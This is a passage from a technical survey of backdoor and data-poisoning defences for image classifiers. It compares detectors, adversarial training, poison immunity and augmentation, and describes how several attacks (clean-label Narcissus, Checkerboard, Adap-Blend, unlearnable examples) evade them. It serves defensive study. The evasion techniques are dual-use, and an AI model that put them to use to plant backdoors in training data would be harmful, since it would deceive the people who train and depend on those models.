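score(x) = average over noisy copies of maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(noisy copy of x)|

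Here pₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k. If the largest change in any class probability for a clean image is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 over three applications of noise, the image scores 0.4. A strong backdoor pattern forces the same answer despite the noise, so a poisoned image might score 0.01. RPP flags low scores, and the defender uses 100 clean samples to set the limit so that about 5% of clean data should fall below it. RPP therefore needs some trusted data, unlike spectral signatures.

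The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples that the detector caught, followed by its false-positive rate.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: fixed chessboard pattern, wrong labels | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| Blend: faint overlaid picture, wrong labels | 91.8% / 4.9% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 98.8% / 6.1% |
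| WaNet: slight warping of the image | 59.6% / 8.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 93.7% / 6.5% |
| Adap-Blend: designed to mix with clean features | 83.6% / 8.2% | 88.0% / 9.3% | 89.0% / 10.4% |
| Narcissus: optimised pattern, correct labels | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

Against Narcissus, spectral signatures did little better than random removal, and activation clustering flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so its poisoned samples keep their correct labels. When an attacker labels a plane as a bird, the image's plane-like features help set it apart from the rest of the bird class. A poisoned picture of a bird already has the features of its class, and the attacker's added pattern shifts them only slightly.

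RPP caught 96.1% of the Narcissus samples but also flagged almost a fifth of the clean data. Another detector in the comparison, ASSET, did better on that attack, catching 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, but its false-positive rate on BadNets was 17.8%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose between the two from these results.

RPP's false-positive rates also exceed their theoretical limit, which Lin and colleagues derive as 5% plus 1/101, or about 6%, for a calibration set of 100 clean samples. The derivation assumes that clean samples in the suspect dataset behave like those in the calibration set. They may not, because the preliminary network has trained on the suspect dataset but probably not on the calibration set, and networks tend to be more stable on samples they have trained on.

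Their other guarantee, that RPP will certainly detect any backdoor pattern above a certain size, warrants even more caution. The proof assumes that a poisoned sample scores below the limit and derives a minimum size for its pattern. This shows that a detected pattern must be at least that large, but not that RPP will detect every pattern of that size.

Unequal class sizes hurt the older methods more than most of the attacks did. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of the ten classes and had the attacker relabel samples from the small classes as the large one. When the small classes were half the size of the large one, spectral signatures caught 55.6% of BadNets samples, down from 93.1%, and activation clustering caught 56.1%, down from 97.8%. At a ratio of 200 to 1, both caught almost nothing, while RPP still caught 83.3% with 14.3% false positives. An attacker needs less poison when classes are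 unequal, so part of this drop may come from smaller poisoned groups. Whatever the cause, the drop is a serious problem for streams, which seldom deliver equal numbers of every class.

### The conditions behind the numbers

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers tested backdoor defences in 183 papers. About 73% of the defences relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. About 58% considered an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run.

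Lin and colleagues did better than most by these standards. They included clean-label attacks, tested RPP itself on several datasets and designed two adaptive attacks against it. One attack used a weaker pattern in more samples. RPP caught 99.7% of these when the classes were of equal size, with 15.9% false positives, but only 46.5% when the classes were imbalanced 200 to 1. The other attack added noise to some of the poisoned samples and left their labels correct, and RPP caught 90.0% of those with classes of equal size. But the comparison of thirteen detectors uses only CIFAR-10 and one type of network, so its percentages may not carry over to other data.

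Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, and their results for spectral signatures look much worse. After the defence was applied on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the backdoor still worked on 41% of marked inputs when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, and on 95% when 20% was. These figures are averages over several attacks and network types.

Some of this failure comes from the small size of the classes. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so poisoning 0.5% of the dataset with wrongly labelled images adds 250 to the target class, a third of the new total. Poisoning 5% adds 2,500, and the clean images become the minority. Tran and colleagues' proof requires less than half of the class to be poisoned, so at the higher rates the method was working well outside the conditions it was designed for. Class size explains less of the 41% at the lowest rate,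 where the poisoned share was still below half.

The team ran every defence with its default settings, so the results probably understate what some of them can do. Metasift, which works on the data before training, was the only defence that kept networks accurate and backdoors inactive on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of more than a million photographs. On CIFAR-100, however, it cut accuracy to about 12%, even without an attack. For more than half of the defences, attack success varied widely between repeated runs of the same experiment. A difference of a few percentage points between two detectors therefore means little unless the tests included repeated runs and more than one dataset.

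### Attacks that weaken the separation

Tran and colleagues described their signature as a barrier to designing backdoors, since an attacker would have to stop the network from learning features that expose the poison. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried to do this with an attack called Adap-Blend. According to Yang and colleagues, it weakens the separation partly by adding "cover" samples, which carry the backdoor pattern but keep their correct labels. The pattern then no longer predicts the target label by itself, so the network is less likely to amplify it into a separate direction, and Δ shrinks.

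The attack's success against these detectors seems to depend heavily on whether the classes are the same size. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, spectral signatures caught 83.6% of Adap-Blend samples when all classes were the same size, but only 16.1% when nine classes were half size. Detection of a related attack by Qi and colleagues, which uses patches instead of a blended picture, fell similarly, from 85.9% with equal classes to 11.7% with unequal ones.

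Attackers can avoid detection more simply by poisoning very few samples. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as *SCR*, describes a clean-label attack that generates a faint, fixed pattern from a formula, without training a model or examining any data first. The pattern is designed to stand out statistically from the ordinary variation of natural images rather than hide among clean features, so a network can learn it from a handful of examples. On CIFAR-10, twenty poisoned images (0.04% of the dataset) were enough to create a backdoor that worked on up to 95.7% of attempts.

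Twenty images are 0.4% of a 5,000-image class. At that share, Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires a distance of 39 standard deviations. In their worst run, 57 leftover images did no lasting harm, but this attack uses only 20 in total. The pattern resembles the chessboard in the BadNets row of the table, which spectral signatures detected easily, but those poisoned samples also had wrong labels. Yang and colleagues tested their attack against 19 defences in all and report that none consistently removed the backdoor without making the model considerably less useful.

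### Subtracting what clean samples can explain

In *SCR*, the team approaches the problem from the defender's side. Clean samples of one class can differ so much that their variation hides the shift caused by a pattern. Yang and colleagues therefore try to remove that variation separately for each sample, using a few trusted examples, 30 per class by default. A sample's features z are compared with the best imitation that a mixture of the trusted features z₁, …, z_M can produce:

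residual = z − (α₁z₁ + … + α_M z_M)

The weights α can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the imitation lies between the trusted samples. For each sample, the method chooses the weights that make the residual as short as possible, with an optional penalty that discourages very uneven weights.

In the case where the first feature varied widely and hid the poison, suppose the trusted samples sit at (−6, −1), (−6, 1), (6, −1) and (6, 1), and the penalty is zero. A clean sample at (5, 0.5) lies inside this rectangle, so the mixture reproduces it and the residual is zero. The closest the mixture can get to a poisoned sample at (5, 10) is (5, 1), which leaves a residual of (0, 9). Another poisoned sample at (−4, 11) leaves a residual of (0, 10). These two poisoned samples are far apart in the first feature, but their residuals point the same way.

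The method looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share, since 30 examples can't represent everything a class may contain and a large residual alone therefore doesn't prove poisoning. It fits two groups to the residuals, one centred on zero and one on an unknown shift, and singles out classes whose shift is unusually large compared with other classes. Within those classes, it flags samples that lie far enough along the shift. It sets this limit by approximating each trusted sample from the others.

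The team tested this on twelve attacks and three datasets, but omitted three attacks on the two larger datasets because the team couldn't make those attacks work well enough there. On each dataset, the method caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples on average, with false positives below 2%. Retraining without the flagged samples brought average attack success below 1%, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 0.3 percentage points of what perfect removal would give.

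These figures are much better than those in Lin and colleagues' table, but the two sets of tests are not comparable. The twelve attacks include Adap-Blend but neither Narcissus nor Checkerboard, and the poisoned share was typically 1% or 5% of the dataset. The method also assumes that the attacker has a single target class. If someone poisoned most of the classes, a large shift would no longer be unusual. Finally, the method needs trusted samples, while the main attraction of the older group detectors is that they work without them.

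### Detecting a backdoor before the model has learned it

All these methods are difficult to use on a stream, chiefly because they detect poison using a network that has already trained on it. Spectral signatures depend on the network having amplified the pattern. Lin and colleagues say that RPP is also meant for networks that have learned the backdoor. With classes of equal size, RPP caught 88.1% of BadNets samples after the network had made 20 passes over the data and 98.5% after 100.

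If a model sees each sample only once, it has not yet learned the backdoor when the first poisoned samples arrive, so a detector cannot find it in the model's features. By the time the features of the poisoned samples stand out, those samples have already changed the model, and repairing it requires stored data and a second round of training.

The group detectors also need many samples at once. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for finite datasets requires a number of samples per class that grows roughly with the number of features divided by ε. With 512 features and 5% poison, that ratio is about 10,000. Fewer samples can be enough in practice, as they were on CIFAR-10. But a batch of 100 samples from ten classes contains only about ten per class, and the direction in which ten samples vary most is largely due to chance. A defender would have to collect many batches before each check, while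 training either paused or continued on unchecked data.

Concept drift can also produce small, separate groups without an attacker. If a company wins its first customers in another country, their messages form a new cluster among the legitimate mail in its spam filter's training data. Spectral signatures may well rank these messages highest for removal.

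## Adversarial training against poisoned data

If an attacker has slightly altered every sample, a filter that removes all the poisoned data leaves nothing to train on. Adversarial training keeps all the data. Researchers developed it to counter a different attack, in which someone alters a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, but a trained network misclassifies it. Adversarial training creates such images during training and teaches the network their correct labels.

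### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training first moves each input to the worst point nearby:

minimise over θ: average over samples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The average in this formula is the adversarial risk. The label y stays the same, assuming that a change δ no larger than ε doesn't alter what the image shows. Researchers call ε the budget. In most of the experiments below, ε limits the change to each pixel separately, and the common budget of 8/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

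A deep network has no simple formula for the worst δ, so the learner approximates it by projected gradient descent. It holds θ fixed, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes a pixel past the limit, the learner puts it back at the limit, which is the projection:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient with respect to x), −ε, ε)

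where α is the step size. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, start from a random δ and take seven steps of ε/5. With a limit of 8 levels, each step is 1.6 levels. A pixel that starts at +3 and keeps moving up goes to 4.6, 6.2 and 7.8, then stops at 8. One that starts at −8 gets only as far as 3.2. The search therefore finds a bad nearby input, though not always the worst one. The learner then makes one ordinary update to θ on the altered input, after several times the usual computation.

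### A bound on the harm from small changes

Tao and colleagues showed why this should also help against poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker replaces a clean input x with a poisoned copy x′ at most ε away and leaves the label alone. When the learner searches around x′, one of the changes open to it is δ = x − x′, which leads straight back to x. The worst loss near x′ is therefore at least as large as the loss at x:

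loss(θ; x, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x′ + δ, y)

Averaging both sides over all the samples shows that, for any θ, the ordinary risk on the clean data is at most the adversarial risk on the poisoned data. A learner that makes the adversarial risk small therefore makes the clean risk small too, without seeing a clean sample. Unlike the bound that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated for filters, this one doesn't require a convex loss, so it covers neural networks.

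The one-number model shows both the use of the bound and its limits. Suppose the attacker raises some honest readings from 0 to 1, and the learner uses ε = 1. The worst change moves a reading directly away from θ, so the worst loss is ½(|θ − x′| + 1)². If the attacker raises ten readings out of a hundred, ordinary training settles at their mean, 0.1, while adversarial training settles at 0. The added 1 makes the total loss behave partly like a sum of plain distances, which is smallest at the median, and ten readings can't move the median. If the attacker raises all hundred readings, both methods settle at 1, so adversarial training gains nothing. The bound still holds exactly, since both it and the loss on honest readings are ½.

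A classifier can do better than this because it can choose which features to rely on. Tao and colleagues analyse a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, 30,000 weak features average +0.01 and −0.01, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. By their formulas, the best classifier for clean data uses all the features and is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can shift every weak feature enough to reverse the sign of its average. The best classifier for the poisoned data gets only 15.9% of clean samples right.

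Adversarial training with the same budget gives the weak features no weight. After poisoning, a weak feature averages −0.01 in the positive class, but the worst-case change applied in training can move it back to +0.01, so relying on it would then do more harm than good. The classifier keeps only the strong feature, which is right 84.1% of the time. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the classifier cannot reach 97.7% without the weak features, which were useful on clean data.

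### Poison that the bound does not cover

An attacker can escape the bound by making larger changes. A sticker covers few pixels but alters them by far more than 8 levels, so the clean image lies outside the region that the learner searches. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents such an attack, in which tiny stickers on training images lower an adversarially trained network's performance on all test data. The proof also fails if the attacker changes labels, because a low loss for the label "dog" does not show that the loss for "cat" is low. Nor does the proof apply to samples that the attacker invented, because they have no clean original.

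The bound also applies to an average over clean data. A single misclassified photograph barely changes that average, and a photograph with a backdoor pattern isn't clean data. A network can therefore have a low adversarial risk and still fail in the way a targeted or backdoor attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues also built a targeted attack on adversarial training. The attack imperceptibly changes a small fraction of correctly labelled training images. Tao and colleagues themselves mention experiments by others in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger.

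A defender also cannot simply choose a very large ε, because this loosens the bound, and minimising a loose bound may not reduce the true loss much. In the one-number model with clean readings at 0, θ = 0 and ε = 5, the bound is 12.5 while the true loss is zero.

Adversarial training sometimes works when it allows large changes to the right part of the input. Tao and colleagues used a dataset in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit reveals the class. Ordinary networks learn to use the digit and ignore the photograph, so their accuracy falls to chance when the digits are replaced at random. An earlier team had tried adversarial training with the same limit on changes to every pixel, and it failed. Tao and colleagues allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, and their networks then correctly classified 89% to 91% of the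 images with randomised digits. This method required knowing which half of the image to distrust, and a defender facing an unknown attacker usually won't know that.

### Results on fully poisoned images

In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image within a budget of 8/255 and kept the labels correct. They used six attacks. Two adjust each image separately so that a previously trained network classifies it either as another class or more confidently as its own. Two more do the same with one shared pattern per class. The fifth adds a random pattern for each class, and the sixth, by Feng and colleagues, trains a second network to generate the changes. The figures are the accuracy of ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, on clean test images.

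| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Each image towards another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image towards its own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| Shared pattern towards another class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| Shared pattern towards its own class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
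| Random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| Changes from a trained generator | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

Several of these attacks reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to about the 10% expected from guessing. The random patterns did slightly more damage than the trained generator and took about six seconds to make, compared with more than five days. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83–87% in every case, close to what it achieves on clean data. Training with random noise within the same limit instead helped very little, so the defence depends on searching for the worst change.

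The defender in this table knew the attacker's budget and matched it. Tao and colleagues also varied the defender's budget against attacks with a limit of 0.5 on the total distance moved. The best defence budget was about 0.4 for the shared patterns, 0.25 for the separately adjusted images and 0.1 for the random patterns. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) compares several kinds of poison and likewise reports that they often fail against a training budget smaller than their own, although these attacks were not designed to survive adversarial training.

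### Training against simulated poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted the idea to targeted attacks and backdoors, which the bound does not cover. Their method runs a small poisoning attack on the model in every training batch. They call the result poison immunity.

The learner first splits each batch at random into images to be used as simulated poison and images to be used as targets. With the paper's usual setting, a batch of 128 gives about 96 poison images and 32 targets. The learner assigns the targets a wrong label, the most common one among the poison images, and adjusts the poison images within the budget so that training on them would make the network more likely to give the targets that label. It then updates θ on both groups with their correct labels. The gradients from the correctly labelled targets counteract the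 effect of the poison, so the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite it.

The adjustment copies a real attack called gradient matching. An attacker would like to train the model on a target x_t with the wrong label, but doesn't control the target's label. The attacker can instead alter correctly labelled images x_p so that their gradient points the same way:

maximise over δ: cosine similarity of [gradient of loss(θ; x_p + δ, y_p)] and [gradient of loss(θ; x_t, y_wrong)]

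Both gradients are with respect to θ. A cosine similarity of 1 means that they point in the same direction, so an update on the altered images moves the model in the same direction as the forbidden update would. A real attacker runs about 250 steps of this search, using a substitute model because the victim's model doesn't exist yet. The defender has the actual model and runs only five steps.

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with several attacks that mostly altered 1% of the images by up to 16 brightness levels. Where possible, the attacker knew the defence and used a substitute model trained with it. Gradient matching against a network trained from scratch succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none with it. In this test, the defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 88.3% and made training take sixteen times as long. Two other attacks, which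 give the poison the same learned features as the target, were tested on a victim that retrained only the network's last layer. They succeeded in every trial without the defence, and in 10% and 15% of trials with it. A third still succeeded in 40% of trials with the defence, in a set-up that the team had to modify for the attack to work at all.

Most of these rates come from only twenty trials, each with one target image. Zero successes in twenty trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, but the drop from 90% is far too large to be chance.

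The comparison below covers the method, ordinary adversarial training and two of the filters from the previous section against one of the attacks on the last layer.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Adversarial training, budget 8 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial training, budget 16 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Poison immunity, a quarter of each batch as poison | 90% | 91.2% |
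| Poison immunity, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% |
| Poison immunity, three-quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% |
| Spectral signatures, given the true number of poisoned images | 0% | 92.1% |

Poison immunity gives up much less accuracy than ordinary adversarial training for similar protection. Both filters did better still, with almost no loss of accuracy. Geiping and colleagues say that this attack favours filters because it places many poisoned images close to one target. They report that their method protected much better than the filters against gradient matching on networks trained from scratch.

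The plots of learned features suggest how the defence works. In an undefended network, the poisoned images surround the target and cause the network to assign it to their class. A defended network assigns poisoned images close to the target to the target's class, despite their labels. It treats them as mislabelled and still classifies the target correctly.

In the backdoor attacks, the attacker put a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, either a noisy chessboard or a small Firefox logo, on 5% of the training data, all in one class. The chessboard backdoor then worked on 70% of patched test images and the logo backdoor on 80%. Searching for the worst possible patch during training took about six hours, and it lowered the chessboard's success only to 63% and left the logo's at 80%. Pasting in patches of random noise cut the chessboard's success to 30% but the logo's only to 66%. Pasting in pieces of other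 training images worked best, cutting both to 26% with 91% accuracy and no extra training time.

That winning version does not search for a worst case, so it has little to do with adversarial training. The optimised patches probably failed because the search is hard. A small patch can go anywhere and contain anything, and following the gradient finds poor solutions. The filters in this test did not remove the backdoors, but 5% of CIFAR-10 is half of one class, the point at which Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures stops applying.

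### Poison designed to survive adversarial training

By 2022, several teams were designing poison to withstand adversarial training. Many of these teams present the poison as protection for data owners, who could alter their photographs before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on the images. They call such data "unlearnable examples".

One way to make them is to add a change p that keeps the loss very low from the start. The network then has little left to learn from the image and relies on the added pattern. Adversarial training disrupts this by searching for a change δ that cancels the pattern. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), Fu, He and colleagues therefore include the learner's search in their own and choose p to

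minimise over p: max over δ of loss(θ; x + p + δ, y)

so that the loss stays low even after the learner has done its worst. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), this method and a successor work only while the training budget is less than half the poison's budget. A learner with a larger budget can presumably cancel enough of the pattern to make the network look at the rest of the image. Against poison of 8/255, a training budget above 4/255 should then be enough.

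In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attacked adversarial training in a setting that had looked safe, where the poison and the training use the same perturbation budget of 8/255. Their poison makes the learned features of images from one class resemble those of another. It lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 percentage points, about seven times the effect of earlier methods. They equate this drop to discarding 83% of the training data, and report that the attack also works against larger training budgets and when only part of the data is poisoned.

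This doesn't contradict the bound, which only limits the harm to the adversarial risk. That risk is high even without poison. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), an adversarially trained network got 18% of clean test images wrong, but 53% wrong when a strong attack altered the images within the budget. Measured by the share of wrong answers, a bound of that size easily allows 13 points of damage.

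The same 2022 paper describes an attack that accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal. The attacker strengthens the weak features instead of reversing them. In the earlier example, a weak feature that averages +0.01 in the positive class rises to +0.03. The learner's worst-case change of 0.02 lowers it only to +0.01, so it still seems useful and the classifier keeps relying on it. That classifier is right 97.7% of the time on clean data, but anyone who can alter test inputs by 0.02 can reverse the weak features and cut its accuracy to about 16%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature would keep about 84% under the same attack.

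On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern. After training on their poison, a network's accuracy on clean images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, while its accuracy under the strong test-time attack fell from 47.0% to 35.4%, so a service that monitored only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of robustness.

Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget of 2ε prevents this for any data. An altered test image lies within ε of a clean image, which lies within ε of its poisoned copy, so searching within 2ε of the copy covers every altered image. In their experiments, a budget of 14/255 worked best against poison of 8/255. It restored accuracy under attack to 48.6%, with 80.0% accuracy on clean images. Someone worried only about poisoning, and not about altered test inputs, would have no reason to use this defence, because the poison had improved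 accuracy on clean images.

The attack also needs control of most of the dataset. Under a weaker test-time attack, the network's accuracy was 50.6% with clean training data, 50.6% with one-fifth of the images poisoned, and 41.5% with nine-tenths poisoned. A company can poison every image in its own dataset before releasing it, but an outsider who contributes a few posts to a public stream can't poison most of the data.

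*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021), by Wang, Wang and Wang, reports greater damage. After adversarial training on one kind of poisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was over 90% on the training images but under 1% on the test images. Training on clean data would also leave a gap, but a much smaller one.

Attacks have continued to improve. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its poison reaches only 74.5% test accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original data, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. The implied 96% baseline appears to come from ordinary training, so part of the gap is probably accuracy that adversarial training usually loses even on clean data. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* claims an even stronger attack, with the best results so far against adversarial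 training at several budgets. Adversarial training still removes most of the damage from the attacks of 2021, but a defender should no longer expect it to make poison harmless when the defence and the attack have equal budgets.

### The price in clean accuracy

In Tao and colleagues' 2021 results, adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.4 points with no attacker present. On harder tasks the loss can be much larger. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.13% to 47.91% on ImageNet, and predicts that poisoned data would lower it further. Few companies would accept that loss to defend against an attack they may never face.

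Adversarial training discards useful but fragile features whether or not an attacker has touched them, as in the example with weak features. Tao and colleagues add that it may widen differences in accuracy between groups, which the average accuracy over all inputs does not show.

A smaller budget preserves more accuracy and may be enough against poison made without the defence in mind, but an attacker who knows the budget can exploit it. Geiping and colleagues found that an attacker with a larger budget than the learner's can get past the defence by adding simulated adversarial noise while making the poison, and the method of Fu and colleagues works in this range. The defender must therefore choose between a budget that greatly reduces accuracy every day and one that a well-informed attacker can exceed.

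### Adversarial training on a stream

Adversarial training suits a stream better than the filters in several respects. It needs no trusted data, stores no old samples and does not require determining whether a cluster of new customers is an attack. After genuine drift, the learner keeps training on the new data. The inequality behind the bound also holds for each sample separately, whatever order the samples arrive in.

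The bound is useful only if the learner makes the adversarial risk small. A learner on a stream does not carry out this minimisation, because it sees each sample once and takes a single step on it. Tao and colleagues also assume that the defender shuffles the data, and they do not consider attackers who exploit the order of the data.

The one-number model shows how much the order of the readings matters. With θ at 0, ε = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a poisoned reading of 10 becomes 11 after the worst-case change and moves θ by 1.1 instead of 1. Ten such readings in a row take θ to 7.2, compared with 6.5 under ordinary training. The honest zeros that follow also move θ more, bringing it below 1 after fourteen readings instead of eighteen. Adversarial training makes the learner respond more strongly to every reading, which benefits an attacker who sends the poison last. A deep network may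 behave better because it has many features it can use, but the method doesn't limit the size of a step.

Poison immunity is also difficult to use with small batches, because it has to divide each batch into poison and targets. A learner that updates on single samples can't make this split, and a batch of eight would provide only about two targets for training.

Geiping and colleagues trained a network with poison immunity, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on poisoned data in the ordinary way. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 10% when the defence stayed on throughout and 100% with no defence. Accuracy on clean images was 88.7%. An operator could in principle reduce computation on the stream by doing the adversarial training offline and letting the stream update only the last layer. The team tested this on a fixed dataset of the same ten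 classes, so it is unclear how long the frozen features would remain useful once the stream began to drift.

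## Other robust training methods: augmentation, isolation and voting

Geiping and colleagues found that pasting pieces of other training images into each picture defended a network against small backdoor patches better than searching for the worst possible patch. Defenders can also weaken poison without adversarial examples by looking for samples that the network learns suspiciously fast, or by dividing the data among many models and letting the models vote.

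### Mixing and cutting images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data, such as flipped or cropped photographs. Most developers already use it to improve accuracy. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested four stronger forms as defences:

- Mixup blends two images and their labels. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a truck and a deer become one picture labelled 70% truck and 30% deer.
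- CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label according to area.
- Cutout blacks out a random rectangle and keeps the label.
- MaxUp makes several augmented copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

The backdoor was a 4-by-4-pixel patch added to CIFAR-10 images of the target class. When the attacker patched every image in that class, the backdoor worked on 100% of attempts and accuracy on clean images was 85%. Mixup changed neither figure, while CutMix lowered the attack's success rate to 36% and raised accuracy to 94%. When the attacker patched only a tenth of the class, the backdoor worked on 57% of attempts without a defence, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix.

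CutMix's nine-point accuracy gain mostly recovers accuracy lost to the poisoning. A network that identifies the target class only by its patch can't recognise clean images of that class, which make up a tenth of the test set.

Mixup failed because a blend with a weight of 0.7 keeps the patch at 70% strength and also keeps 70% of the target label, so the patch still predicts the label. CutMix can cover the patch while keeping most of the target label, or paste the patch into a deer image whose label stays mostly "deer".

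Borgnia and colleagues also tested the gradient-matching attack from the previous section, altering 1% of the images by up to 16 brightness levels. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's.

| Augmentation | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
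| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The three mildest methods lose no accuracy, as the paper's title promises, but an adaptive attacker still beats them in most trials. The two methods that nearly stopped the basic attack lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6 points, and only MaxUp remained reasonably effective against the adaptive attack. Each figure comes from twenty trials, so small differences mean little. CutMix, oddly, did better against the adaptive attack than the basic one, but the difference is about three trials.

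More recent work tends to combine augmentation with other methods. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) defends semi-supervised learning, in which most of the training images have no labels. Blurring the images and learning more slowly and cautiously from the unlabelled ones reduced attack success from 90% to 1%, but also reduced clean accuracy. Mixing images then recovered some of that accuracy and also spread the backdoor pattern across all classes.

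Attackers have adapted to augmentation too, and *ARMOR* (2025) presents a way to make unlearnable examples that survive it. Attackers can also plant backdoors through the augmentation code itself. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) demonstrates three such backdoors and urges developers to inspect any external code they use.

Augmentation would be easy to run on a stream. Mixing requires only the samples in the current batch, adds little computation and doesn't penalise new kinds of honest data. A learner that updates on one sample at a time could still use cutout. However, these tests all used a fixed dataset. Mixing also only weakens the link between a pattern and a label, and doesn't prevent a general shift. In the one-number model, blending ten poisoned readings of 10 with ninety honest zeros leaves the average of the batch at 1, so θ moves as far as before.

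### Isolating what the network learns too fast

A model can learn a patch that always comes with the same label much more easily than it can learn to recognise birds in all their variety. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned a tenth of the data. The loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones in all nine attacks, and in six of them the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes over the data. They argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a pattern that is hard to learn either works less often or needs more poisoned samples.

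Deleting the samples with the lowest loss is not enough, because some poisoned samples have a high loss and the strongest attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 left. Waiting until later in training doesn't help, since many clean images also have a low loss by then. After 20 passes of ordinary training on data poisoned with a fixed patch, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned.

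Li and colleagues therefore change the training itself:

1. For 20 passes, replace each sample's loss with sign(loss − γ) × loss, where γ is 0.5. Above 0.5 this is ordinary training. Below 0.5 the sign flips, so the update pushes the loss back up.
2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on all the data for 60 passes to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, use a very small learning rate to raise the loss on the isolated samples, which breaks the link between pattern and label.

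With this change, all 500 isolated images in the fixed-patch test were poisoned, up from 26%. Li and colleagues explain that the loss on poisoned samples falls fast enough to get past the limit, while the loss on clean samples hovers around it. This explanation is loose, because the reversal applies to poisoned samples too, but the improvement is clear.

The last step matters more than the isolation. That dataset contained 5,000 poisoned images, so removing 500 of them and retraining from scratch left the backdoor working 100% of the time. Raising the loss on the same 500 cut its success rate to 3%, presumably because they share their pattern and label with the other 4,500.

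Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. It was least effective against attacks that used a faint overlaid picture (16% success), a pattern that varies from image to image (18%) or a combination of ordinary features from existing classes (30%). With half of the dataset poisoned, it kept all four attacks tested below 28% success, but with 70% poisoned, two of them succeeded more than 60% of the time.

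Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%. Isolation took about four minutes, compared with 40 minutes for ordinary training. Li and colleagues also report slightly better clean accuracy with the defence than without it after training on poisoned data, but that comparison is a bit unfair because the defence used augmentation in step 3 and the undefended networks did not. Augmentation would have weakened the backdoors in those networks.

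### When poison is not learned first

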